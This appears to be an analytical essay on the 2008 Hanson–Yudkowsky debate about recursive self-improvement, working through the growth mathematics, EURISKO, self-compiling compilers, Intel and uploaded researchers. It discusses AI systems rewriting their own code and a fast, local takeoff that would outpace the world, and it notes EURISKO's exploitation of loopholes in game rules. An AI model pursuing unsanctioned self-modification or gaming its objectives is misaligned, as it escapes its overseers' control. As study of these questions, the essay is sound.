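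A tiny change in *k* can make an enormous difference if it takes *k* past 1. If *k* had been 0.9994 instead of 1.0006, each split would have led to about 1,667 splits in all (1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)) before the chain died out. At 1.0006, the number of splits keeps doubling about every 1,155 generations.

Yudkowsky used *k* as a metaphor for how much further improvement each improvement leads to. It has the same role as the ratio *r* in the series that represents his 1998 analysis. He warned that the comparison with uranium is inexact, because a programmer cannot repeat the same improvement to the same line of code. Each improvement has to be new, so *k* is at best an average and may change along the way. Fermi could also calculate *k* in advance from measurements, but nobody knew how to do that for an AI.

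An *insight* is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. To show how evolution manages without insights, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. After enough of these special cases, a general ability to add would no longer help them survive, so they never evolve it. A person who understands addition can skip the special cases. Hanson agreed that insights matter but thought that most are narrow and only a few are broad. He later compared minds to cities. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the others.

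Yudkowsky also listed "magic", meaning improvements that a more intelligent mind may find but that nobody today can imagine, much as the Victorians failed to imagine nanotechnology. This is a reason to expect surprises, but it does not explain how any one improvement would lead to the next.

### Five levels

Yudkowsky sorted the causes of any achievement into five levels. He called the boundaries between them "semi-arbitrary".

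| Level | A person designing a bridge | An AI writing a chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what builds the mind | Natural selection | The AI's programmers, and perhaps later the AI itself |
| Cognitive: the algorithms the mind runs on | The brain's circuits | The AI's own algorithms |
| Metaknowledge: knowing how to find things out | Science and mathematics | Methods for solving programming problems |
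| Knowledge | How gravity works | How chess works |
| Object: the task itself | The bridge | The chess program |

Each level shapes the ones below it, so a change near the top of the table should have wider effects than one near the bottom. In people, changes at the lower levels rarely affect the top two. An engineer who builds an excellent bridge may learn something about bridges, or even about how to do research, but her brain still works the same way.

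Suppose an AI stores and retrieves its memories with an algorithm called X, and someone asks it to write a better one. This looks like an ordinary programming task, and the AI approaches it with the knowledge and algorithms it already has. But if it succeeds, it can replace X in its own code with the new algorithm, X+1. It will then use X+1 for everything it does, including its next attempt to improve its memory. Its work on the task has become part of the process that builds its mind, so the object level and the metacognitive level are now the same. By contrast, a neuroscientist who discovered a better way for brains to store memories would still store her own memories the old way.

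Hal Finney, a professional programmer, questioned whether "better" was well defined here, since a new algorithm might store memories faster but retrieve them more slowly. He also said he would not expect many standard algorithms to improve significantly. Yudkowsky answered that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could judge a change by how much it helped with everything else. A less sophisticated one would not, and its programmers would have to do most of the work. That answers the question about measurement, but not Finney's doubt about how much room there is for improvement, because X+1 might be only 1% better than X and of no help in finding X+2.

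### The compiler that compiles itself

Yudkowsky's simplest test case was an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster without changing what they do. A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile itself, and the new version runs faster but follows the same logic. If the new version then compiles the original source code, it produces the same machine code as before, so the improvement stops after one round.

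Yudkowsky noticed an exception, since some compilers might have more possible optimisations than they have time to consider. A faster version would get through more of them in the same time and so produce a still faster version. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20% faster. It can do 20% more optimising in the time available, so the next version is 20% × 1.2 = 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 20% × 1.24 = 24.8% faster, and the next is 24.96%.

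The additional gains are 20, 4, 0.8 and 0.16 percentage points, each a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2 and the gains add up to 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25. The compiler never becomes more than 25% faster than the original, however many times it compiles itself.

On the same assumptions, a better compiler with a first gain of 50% would gain 100% in total, and one with a first gain of 90% would gain 900%. The total gain would be unlimited only if the first round at least doubled the compiler's speed. These figures are generous because they assume that every extra minute of searching is as productive as the last, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic. A real compiler would probably find the most useful optimisations early, and *k* would fall from one round to the next.

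### EURISKO

Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Lenat wrote it because an earlier program of his, AM, had stalled. AM appeared in 1976 and discovered mathematical concepts using heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what was worth exploring. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM seemed to bring superintelligent machines to "our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, wrote that AM stalled because it failed to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The obvious remedy was to let a program study heuristics the way AM had studied mathematics.

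Getting a program to improve heuristics turned out to be much harder than Lenat expected. AM had worked by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that Lisp suited mathematics so well that a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another, but the same changes to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule. He therefore designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that a small change was more likely to make sense. Heuristics in EURISKO could then work on other heuristics, including the ones that changed heuristics.

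EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. EURISKO simulated battles, compared the winning designs with the losing ones and turned the differences into new rules. One rule was that the best design was usually close to an extreme but not at it. Most players brought about 20 large ships to the 1981 national tournament. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the tournament rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships.

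Lenat divided the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and EURISKO. The program had used 1,300 hours of computer time on the game, and after every 12 hours or so he had removed the heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. Most of its discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

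EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in elementary mathematics over 500 hours. Lenat counted 11 valuable new heuristics among the results, but none that was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that so many great mathematicians had explored these subjects that little was left to find by simple methods.

The program was least successful at changing the way it ran. Lenat had stored the procedure for choosing its topics, tasks and rules in a form that it could edit. According to Lenat, its attempts "always resulted in bugs", partly because it had too little knowledge of programming. Changes to heuristics were also laborious to test, because the only way to tell whether a heuristic was good was to see what it led to. That might mean creating and testing a dozen new concepts, which took roughly ten times as much work as testing one. So the deeper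 changes, which in Yudkowsky's scheme should have had the widest effects, took the most work to evaluate.

EURISKO is good evidence that access to one's own code is not enough for explosive growth. The program could change nearly everything outside a small core that Lenat had sealed off, yet it ran out of useful improvements even with his help. This fits well with Hanson's remark about wisdom. EURISKO is much weaker evidence about an AI that understands programming as well as Lenat did, because such an AI would lack the weakness that Lenat blamed for the bugs.

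### Insight or knowledge

Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked insight. It made some changes blindly and others by following simple rules, so it could only try possibilities close to what it already had. Because it had no general understanding of what makes a heuristic good, it could not skip the bad ones.

Lenat thought EURISKO had known too little. He went on to start Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense facts by hand until the system knows enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat was "wasting his life" on Cyc. In *I Heart Cyc* (1 December), Hanson objected that anyone who thought so highly of EURISKO should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it. Lenat had concluded that researchers pay too much attention to a program's architecture, or overall design, and too little to what it knows. Hanson saw that if architecture is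 overrated, an AI is less likely to take off suddenly by redesigning its own.

Yudkowsky replied that almost everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing all the English words in an AI with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with little more than simple mathematics. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they heard or spoke were replaced with a random symbol. That is true, but the person could still recognise Paris on arriving there, whereas Cyc had only words about it.

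The two explanations of EURISKO's failure are compatible, since an insight into how to design heuristics is itself a kind of knowledge, but they lead to different expectations about how quickly an AI would improve. An AI that lacks a few deep insights about minds might improve very suddenly once it has them, whereas one that lacks millions of ordinary facts will probably improve gradually as it learns them. Language models later acquired an enormous amount of ordinary knowledge by training on text. This supports Lenat's view that an AI needs to know a great deal, but not his method of typing it in.

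### Why the mouse was not enough

Yudkowsky's short answer to the UberTool challenge was that a computer mouse "isn't recursive enough", because it helps people with particular tasks but does not change the brains that invent new tools. He added that there might have been reason to worry if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

Yudkowsky explained this at more length in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (26 November). Word processing makes it easier to move text around, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good arguments and sentences. If Engelbart overestimated the part a computer could help with by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20% would be only 2%. The same applies to designing computers, if the hard part happens in the designer's head. Better tools would also not give ordinary users Engelbart's ability. Yudkowsky cited the shutdown menu in Windows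 Vista, which 43 people at Microsoft had worked on or argued about for over a year, with an unimpressive result.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small team gets most of its technology from other people. If UberTool produced only 1% of the progress it used, making its own researchers 50% more productive would speed up its progress by 0.5%. To pull ahead of the world, it would have to produce much more of that progress itself.

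Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than the tools of the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky said he had meant the 10% as a generous guess about Engelbart's plan to make people more intelligent. He was concerned with the part of the gain that went into making still better tools, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

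The mouse is a convenient example for his argument, however, because compilers and chip-design programs do far more to help people build better computers. The day after his post on Engelbart, he acknowledged that some uses of computers to improve computers were close to being cycles. His point about dependence on the outside world is stronger. It explains why Engelbart's team could not have pulled far ahead even with much better tools, and it applies equally to an AI project that relies on other people's chips and research.

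### Whether humanity already improves itself

Hanson also objected to the definition. He argued that many important innovations let people change something they previously had to accept, and that each makes it easier to improve other things. He asked, "Why aren't all these changes 'recursive'?" and why only changes to mental architecture should have that name.

Tyler made the same objection more forcefully in the comments on *Recursive Self-Improvement*. Computers had been helping to design better computers for decades and were doing more of the work in each generation. He argued that people think with brains full of culture and surrounded by machines, and that this combined system has been improving itself all along, so looking only at the neurons misses the part that is changing. He even saw feedback in human evolution, because brains had helped to choose the mates who produced the next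 generation of brains.

Yudkowsky dismissed the last example. A Stone Age woman did not choose a man because she foresaw that a slight mutation in his visual cortex would make other useful mutations possible later. Choosing a mate changes which genes spread but gives evolution no foresight. Tyler partly agreed, since he thought the new thing about the future would be deliberate design, as opposed to selection. He also expected progress to speed up once humans were no longer involved.

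Yudkowsky's main reply was that inventing agriculture is different from rewriting one's own source code, and that people have to accept this before they can argue about whether the two are likely to behave alike. He expected them to behave very differently, because people underestimate the power of brain circuitry they cannot observe. For example, telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment does not produce science. Hanson answered that any new thing can look unprecedented or familiar depending on which features one emphasises, so the question was which features matter.

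Yudkowsky was right that it helps to have separate names for the two. But his own examples show that whether a process rewrites its own thinking is a poor guide to whether it will keep accelerating:

| Process | Does it rewrite its own thinking? | Value of *k* |
|---|---|---|
| The self-compiling compiler | Yes, but only to make it faster | 0.2 |
| EURISKO | Yes, mostly | Below 1 in the end |
| Engelbart's tools | No | Well below 1, in Yudkowsky's estimate |
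| Human knowledge | No | Above 1, in Yudkowsky's estimate |

The last row is the most awkward for him. In the same post, he wrote that knowledge had generated more knowledge with *k* above 1 while human brains stayed roughly the same. In a postscript, he said he was no longer sure that knowledge had grown exponentially, though he still thought the production of goods had.

Another commenter asked whether people modifying the genes that control their brain development would count as the same kind of recursion. It should count under the five levels, because people would have taken over from natural selection at the metacognitive level. Yudkowsky replied that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would have a huge effect on society, but was not the kind of feedback loop he meant. He had said that the returns would be slow, because scientists knew so little about how genes affect brains and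 each generation would take 18 years to grow up. So he was already judging recursion partly by its strength and speed, which his definition did not mention.

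## Strong and sustained recursion

By early December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about recursion for three weeks without agreeing on what the word meant. Hanson asked for a precise definition on 4 December, and Yudkowsky answered with an equation the next day.

### Hanson's request

Hanson made the request in the comments on *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, his post about business plans that forecast a slow start and then a nearly vertical rise in sales. He thought that Yudkowsky's forecast for AI had the same shape and that the feedback behind it was ordinary. He took "recursion" to mean that one kind of growth makes another easier. For example, larger populations contain more people to invent things, cheaper transport lets industries operate on a larger scale, and cheaper storage of information lets companies study more of what they do. He added that new ventures almost always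 have a coherent story to justify their forecasts.

Yudkowsky replied that a scenario becomes recursive when a new feedback loop connects the final output of a chain of improvements to the design of something near the start of the chain. His example was that minds, which evolution used to make, would in future be made by other minds. Hanson answered that his own examples had new loops too. Better transport lets the economy specialise more, including in transport, which then improves faster, and Yudkowsky's description doesn't clearly exclude this case.

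### Buying bonds

Yudkowsky began *Sustained Strong Recursion* (5 December) with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After hearing about compound interest, the friend buys a ten-year bond for $10,000. It pays $500 a year, which he also spends. He points out that he has used his earnings to increase his earning power, and asks why that isn't recursion.

His total earnings after *t* years used to be 100,000*t* dollars and are now 100,500*t*. His yearly earnings rose only once, because the extra $500 one year doesn't increase the extra $500 the next. For the feedback to be *sustained*, it has to happen repeatedly.

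The friend then suggests other habits. Yudkowsky tests them by imagining that $10,000 falls out of the sky and asking whether it makes any long-term difference to what the friend earns. With bonds that pay 5%, the results are as follows:

| The friend's habit | What the $10,000 adds to next year's income | Kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one bond and spends the payments | Nothing | A single gain |
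| Buys a $100 bond every year | Nothing | Repeated, but the amount does not depend on his earnings |
| Invests 0.1% of everything he receives | $0.50 | Sustained but extremely weak |
| Invests half of any money he finds | $250 | Strong |

In the last version of the story, the friend starts with $100,000 in bonds and reinvests 80% of the payments. His holdings *y* then grow by 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% a year:

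dy/dt = 0.04*y*, so *y* = 100,000 × e^(0.04*t*).

They double about every 17 or 18 years. An extra $10,000 in bonds at the start would be worth about $71,000 after 50 years if he reinvested yearly.

The test works well for separating a single gain from a loop, but less well for separating a weak loop from a strong one. The friend who invests 0.1% of everything has the same kind of equation as the friend who reinvests 80%, with a lower growth rate. At 0.005% a year, money in his loop grows exponentially but takes about 14,000 years to double. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a genuine recursion and said only that any stronger one would easily outpace it.

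### Intel's engineers

Tyler had been arguing that computers already helped people design better computers. Yudkowsky restated this in a sentence about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He used the term loosely to mean exponential progress in computing, with a doubling time of 18 months. Tyler said that he had not written the sentence but would happily defend it.

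Yudkowsky applied the same test to the chipmaker Intel. He asked how much its engineers' progress in 2008 would slow down if they could use only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed in boxes so that they could not copy the technology.

Ten years of 18-month doublings multiplies computing power by about a hundred. Yudkowsky guessed that this would hardly affect chip research, and that chips would double every 19 months if Intel used the old computers and every 17 if it used the new ones. On those figures, each doubling of computing power speeds up research by less than 1%. He reasoned that Intel probably spent far less on computers than on salaries and factories, so computing power was unlikely to be holding its research back. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

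A former Intel employee who signed as Jed wrote in the comments that the relationship between computing power and progress was probably close to linear. Jed had spent two years in process engineering, finding ways to manufacture smaller circuits. The slowest paths through a chip limit its speed, and engineers find them with physical simulations. Better simulations let them leave a smaller safety margin. Intel also could not simply link many old computers together, because software that runs well on large numbers of processors is hard to write and harder to change. Yudkowsky thanked Jed and said he had "no idea" that Intel depended so heavily on simulating the physics of its chips.

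When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed gave a more mixed answer. With computers from ten years in the future, the chip design cycle might run hundreds of times faster. But developing a new manufacturing process takes a lot of physical experiments, many of which would not go any faster, so Jed cautiously assumed no gain there. Because the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel might produce much more radical designs without fitting in more transistors any sooner.

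This shows a weakness in the test, which can give opposite results depending on whether one adds or removes computing power. Suppose each 18-month doubling takes nine months of design, which speeds up in proportion to computing power, and nine months of factory experiments, which do not. Computers a hundred times faster would cut the total to just over nine months, so progress would only double. Computers a hundred times slower would stretch it to 909 months, or about 76 years. Intel would find ways to adapt long before that, and Jed expected it to fall back on very conservative designs. But the engineers could depend heavily on their computers and still not get from better ones the large gains that a forecast of explosive growth requires.

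Tyler objected that Yudkowsky had done "the wrong sum". He agreed that Intel's chips had only a small direct effect on work inside Intel, but said they also helped the people who wrote the software Intel used, the people who designed screens and keyboards, and everyone who put useful information on the internet. To find out how strong the whole loop was, one would have to give the new computers to the whole world. Nobody in the thread tried to estimate the result. Tyler's point shows that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, though it doesn't show that the larger loop is strong.

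### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky then imagined that Intel's engineers were *uploads*, human minds running as software, and that they ran on the chips they designed. Everyone else on the planet, including Intel's customers and investors, ran on those chips too. He also supposed that robots gave them hands and senses fast enough to keep up with their thinking.

He did not expect this to happen. Faster researchers are easier to put into an equation than more intelligent ones, but he did not think they made a very interesting model of an intelligence explosion, because they gain speed without becoming more intelligent. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it cannot do in four years what a human does in one.

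Let *R*(*t*) be the speed of computers after time *t* spent on research. In convenient units, Moore's law is *R*(*t*) = e^*t*. Ordinary engineers think at a constant speed, so a calendar year always gives them a year of thinking. Past data therefore cannot show whether chip improvement depends on calendar time or on the time engineers spend thinking and experimenting. Yudkowsky pointed out that a law based on the number of times Mars has gone round the Sun would fit the data equally well, but that what we know about causes favours a law based on the engineers' work.

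Now let *y* be the total time the uploads have spent thinking, as they experience it. Their computers have reached the speed *R*(*y*). Uploads on computers twice as fast do two years of thinking in each calendar year, so *y* increases at the rate *R*(*y*):

dy/dt = *R*(*y*) = e^*y*.

To solve this, rewrite it as e^(−*y*) dy = dt and integrate both sides, which gives −e^(−*y*) = *t* − *C* for some constant *C*. Then

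*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*),

and the speed of the computers is e^*y* = 1/(*C* − *t*). As *t* approaches *C*, the speed passes every finite level. If *y* starts at 0, *C* is 1.

The uploads pass the test easily. If someone gives them chips that are six doublings ahead but doesn't tell them how to make the chips, their research immediately runs 2⁶ = 64 times as fast. They might not feel any different, but the planets would appear to move more slowly.

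### How long it takes to reach infinity

With doublings every 18 months, it is possible to work out when the speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky described the process in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. The uploads now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of thinking take nine calendar months, the next 18 take four and a half, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

In the differential equation, if *y* is measured in months, the speed is 2^(*y*/18) and the total time is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. This is ten months less than in the stepwise version because the uploads benefit from each improvement as soon as they make it, instead of waiting until the speed has doubled and then all upgrading at once. If they upgraded at each half-doubling, when the chips were √2 times as fast, the total would be about 31 months. Yudkowsky used the steps to explain the equation without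 mentioning the difference. The difference does not affect his argument because both totals are finite.

He did not believe the speed would become infinite, since known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares such results to the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. Such a model can still describe the growth well until something it leaves out becomes important.

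One way to include limits is to change *R*. Yudkowsky supposed that in the ordinary world chips would stop improving in 2020 and resume only after a hard-won breakthrough in 2030. The uploads would reach the same obstacle and need ten years of thinking to get past it. If they had started at human speed in 2008, their speed would have doubled eight times by the time they reached it. They would be thinking 256 times as fast as humans, so the ten years of thinking would take about two weeks. *R* might also flatten permanently as chips approached physical limits.

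Another limit is the time it takes to build things. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Suppose the uploads need at least one calendar month for each doubling. The first five doublings take about 35 months, as before, and make them 32 times as fast. After that, their speed doubles every month, which is a factor of about 4,000 a year but still ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky assumed fast robots to avoid a limit of this kind, and said that if hands and senses were the bottleneck, *R* should describe progress in those instead. But faster robots would not speed up every chemical reaction in a chip factory.

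The model also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking. One commenter asked how much of Moore's law came from the growing number of people working on chips, and nobody in the thread answered. If progress stayed steady only because the industry kept hiring, each doubling must have needed more work than the one before. The uploads double their speed each time, so if each doubling needs 50% more work than the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and the total time rises from 36 months to 72. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, they all take 18 months, and the uploads do no better than the original Moore's law. If each needs more than twice as much, progress slows down.

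### Earlier versions of the equation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already derived Yudkowsky's equation in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999). He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge *W* multiplies the speed of computers, so that speed is e^*W*. When humans add to knowledge at a steady rate, this gives Moore's law. When he let computers do the research instead, he got dW/dt = e^*W* and the same infinite speed as Yudkowsky.

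He then called his own assumption "surely too optimistic". Independent inventions multiply one another's effects, as when a better algorithm halves the work and a better circuit doubles the speed. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it may take more computing. So Moravec tried weaker assumptions. If the power of each computer grows only in proportion to knowledge, and so does the number of computers, then total computing power grows as *W*². To his surprise, growth still became infinite in a finite time.

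Sandberg describes an older model in which better technology adds researchers instead of speeding them up. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed it in 1985. Once machines are about as capable as computer scientists, money spent on computers enlarges the research community. The larger community makes computers cheaper sooner, so the same money buys even more researchers. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, and the spending adds the equivalent of the entire human research community in the first year, growth becomes infinite within five years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes between 21 and 22 years. Strong feedback can therefore produce infinite growth even from a very small start, although the extra 17 years is a long delay by the standards of the 2008 debate.

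### Does recursion always speed things up?

In the comments, Yudkowsky explained that, in general, "adding a recursion" means replacing a process that follows *y* = *F*(*t*) with one that follows dy/dt = *F*(*y*). The input to *F* is then what the process has accumulated instead of the time that has passed.

| Original process, *y* = *F*(*t*) | Recursive version, dy/dt = *F*(*y*) |
|---|---|
| log *t* | Roughly *t* log *t* |
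| √*t* | *t*²/4 |
| *t* | e^*t* |
| *t*² | 1/(1 − *t*), infinite at *t* = 1 |
| e^*t* | −ln(1 − *t*), infinite at *t* = 1 |

The right-hand column uses convenient starting values: 2.7 for the logarithm, just above 0 for the square root, 1 for *t* and *t*², and 0 for e^*t*.

Yudkowsky offered the rule partly to show that recursion does not guarantee an explosion. He wrote that the recursive version would be slower than the original if the returns were sublinear. Returns are sublinear if doubling the input less than doubles the output. This is true of the square root and, for large enough inputs, of the logarithm, one of his own examples.

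This is wrong as a general statement. At *t* = 100, the square root is 10 and its recursive version is 2,500, while the logarithm is about 4.6 and its recursive version is about 500. Sublinear returns do keep growth below exponential, as a table of growth rates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows for the square root, but growth can still be faster than it would be without recursion.

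The recursive version can be slower near the beginning. With the square root, it stays behind the original until *t* is about 2.5. With the logarithm, it never grows if *y* starts at 1, because log 1 is 0. The same slow start happens to the uploads if their first chips run them at a tenth of human speed, because 18 months of thinking then takes them 15 years. As long as more thinking always produces better chips, they stay behind human engineers until they have done as much thinking in total. If progress stalls while they are slower than humans, they never catch up. Yudkowsky had this kind of case in mind when he said that a recursive process can get stuck for a billion years if its output is flat.

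His remark is also right if the original trend was exponential because of outside help. Suppose chips have improved exponentially because companies keep adding money and people. If uploads took over, received no further help and had square-root returns, their chips would eventually fall behind the old trend.

Another problem with Yudkowsky's rule is that one could just as well make a process recursive by substituting *y* for *t* in its rate of increase. A process that follows *y* = *t*² increases at the rate 2*t*, so this substitution gives dy/dt = 2*y* and exponential growth, whereas his rule gives dy/dt = *y*² and growth to infinity in finite time. The problem doesn't arise in his main example because e^*t* is its own rate of increase, so both methods give the same equation. His rule makes sense for the uploads because *R* is the speed of a computer, which is also the rate at which an upload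 accumulates thinking time.

The rule makes less sense for the bonds. Yudkowsky turned *y* = *At* into dy/dt = *Ay*, but *A* is $100,000 a year in the first equation and 4% a year in the second. The second equation describes an investor correctly, but it follows from the decision to reinvest and the interest rate, not from the formula for a salary. Applying the rule to an AI would require knowing how the AI's output affects its rate of improvement, which was the point in dispute.

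### Hanson's dilemma

Hanson's first comment on the post offered Yudkowsky two definitions of recursion. The first was accelerating growth, but then nobody knew whether any particular case, such as faster researchers working on speed, would be recursive. The second was a loop in which each kind of growth encourages the next. Such loops were common, but many did not accelerate. Under either definition, calling AI recursive would not show that its growth would explode.

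Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and gave his rule instead. Hanson read the rule as adding one more power to the growth equation and asked how Engelbart could then be "not recursive enough", since a process either has the extra power or does not. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart lacked strong, sustained recursion. In the story's terms, Engelbart had bought bonds that paid very little interest, and the interest did not buy him many more bonds.

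Hanson noticed that Yudkowsky was now using two tests for recursion. Yudkowsky used a differential equation when he discussed uploads, but not when he discussed Intel. For Intel, he asked only whether better computers helped the company make better computers, which sounded like the definition Hanson had assumed all along.

Yudkowsky replied that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, not something "true or false of a given system". For Intel, the question is which version is real. In one, much better or much worse computers would greatly change the pace of research, and this feedback could explain why chips improved exponentially. In the other, they would have only "small fractional effects", and the exponential would need a different explanation. Perhaps customers care about how many times faster a new chip is, so Intel spends whatever it takes to achieve a certain multiple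 and no more.

This improves on the definition he had given the day before because it turns an argument about a word into a question that someone could investigate. Jed's comments show that people with the right experience could say something useful about it. It also explains why Yudkowsky could call it weak recursion when Intel's engineers *use* computers and strong recursion when they *run on* computers.

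In his last comment, Hanson said he did not know what distinguished a "tremendous" influence from a "fractional" one. He thought Yudkowsky might be able to define the difference in a very simple model, but did not see how to extend that definition to more realistic models. He also doubted a reader's suggestion that recursion meant replacing calendar time with the researchers' own time, because this seemed to make sense only if a single quantity was growing.

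In another exchange, Hanson had made a related complaint about models in which only the researchers' speed matters. Economists usually start with one total for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed of thought and training. Yudkowsky thought this hid an important difference, since a hundred times as many researchers cannot do in one year what the original group could do in a hundred. With computers a hundred times as powerful, one could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or choose any mixture of the two. The best choice must be at least as good as pure speed, so he thought his speed-only model set a minimum.

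He also complained that Hanson's paper on machine intelligence took Moore's law as given and left out faster minds. Sandberg similarly describes the main model as one in which faster economic growth does not speed up technology. The economy in that model still doubles in months instead of years, because people can manufacture machine workers far faster than they can raise children. Sandberg also reports that Hanson tried a version in which technology did respond to the economy and reached the same main conclusions.

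Hanson was right that a simple test on one quantity can mislead. In one of the growth models that Sandberg reviews, research depends on both existing knowledge and capital, such as laboratories and machines, and knowledge helps the economy build more capital. Suppose that doubling either knowledge or capital alone makes research about 1.5 times as fast. Someone who tested only knowledge would find diminishing returns and conclude that the loop was too weak to produce explosive growth. But doubling both makes research about 2.3 times as fast. Because growth in knowledge eventually makes capital grow too, the combined loop leads to infinite growth in a finite time, even with a fixed population. The test has to let everything in the loop respond, which is roughly what Tyler had said about Intel and the rest of the world.

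### What the definition settles

Yudkowsky's post uses "sustained" in a fairly exact sense. The output of each round must increase the output of the next, and this must continue. Buying a single bond doesn't qualify, and neither does buying a fixed amount of bonds every year, because the earlier returns don't increase the later ones.

"Strong" can describe how much a little extra output adds to growth now, or how that effect changes as output accumulates. The first sense separates the friend who invests 0.1% from the one who reinvests 80%. The second separates the investor from the uploads, though Yudkowsky treated both as cases of strong feedback. The investor's money keeps doubling every 17 or 18 years, while the uploads' speed becomes infinite in about two or three years. A higher interest rate would shorten the investor's doubling time, but the money would still never become infinite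 in a finite time.

If a quantity *y* grows at the rate *f*(*y*), the time it takes to increase by a small amount is that amount divided by *f*(*y*). The quantity becomes infinite in a finite time exactly when the sum of these times, from its starting value to infinity, is finite. The sum is finite when *f*(*y*) is e^*y* or *y*², but not when it is *y*.

Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that *y* becomes infinite in finite time if it grows at a rate of *y* raised to any power greater than 1, although a power close to 1 delays this for a long time. If *y* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *y*^1.01, it becomes infinite at *t* = 100, whereas it never does if it grows at the rate *y*. But at *t* = 10 the first process has grown about 38,000-fold and the second about 22,000-fold, so they would be hard to tell apart with ordinary measurement error.

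## Whether strong recursion implies a fast and local takeoff

Yudkowsky's equation describes what strong, sustained recursion would do, but it does not show that a real AI will have it or that a single project could keep the benefits to itself. He argued for both claims in early December 2008, beginning with *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He expected one AI to become able, within weeks or hours, to produce technology that would take people decades. He wrote that most critics doubted the takeoff would be fast, whereas Hanson doubted it would be local.

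### "Flatline or FOOM"

Yudkowsky's main argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years with roughly constant effort, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate.
2. Human brains have hardly changed in the last ten thousand years, but knowledge and technology have grown exponentially or a little faster.
3. An AI that can redesign itself joins the end of this chain to its beginning, because its inventions include better versions of the inventor.
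4. A chain that feeds back into itself in this way should either stop or explode. It would advance at a pace people could follow only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

Yudkowsky called gradual improvement, the possibility between stalling and a fast takeoff, an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". His examples of self-improvement that stalled were the self-compiling compiler and EURISKO, and he expected a young AI to stall too without its programmers' help. He admitted some loopholes in his argument, such as that intelligent design might suffer diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

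His own model of uploaded engineers gives a way to check how narrow the keyhole is. In that model, researchers run on the chips they design, and the first doubling of speed takes 18 months. Suppose that each doubling needs a fixed multiple of the work that the previous one needed. Ten doublings, which make the researchers about a thousand times as fast, then take the following times:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
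|---|---|
| The same | 3 years |
| 1.5 times as much | Just under 6 years |
| Twice as much | 15 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 50 years |
| 3 times as much | 170 years |

Only the middle row gives steady exponential growth, so Yudkowsky was right that this outcome is unlikely. But a fairly wide range of diminishing returns produces a takeoff that lasts for years or decades, even if growth eventually explodes or fades. The times also depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it took a week instead of 18 months, ten doublings would take two weeks in the first row and about eight months in the fourth. A takeoff within weeks or hours therefore needs a fast start as well as strong feedback.

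Yudkowsky argued for a fast start by counting computer operations. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He saw nothing special about the range between those numbers, and he compared expecting the required number of steps to fall within it to expecting a particular lottery ticket to win. He therefore thought an AI that underwent an intelligence explosion at all would probably need either less than a week or more than a century, and in the second case a faster AI would overtake it.

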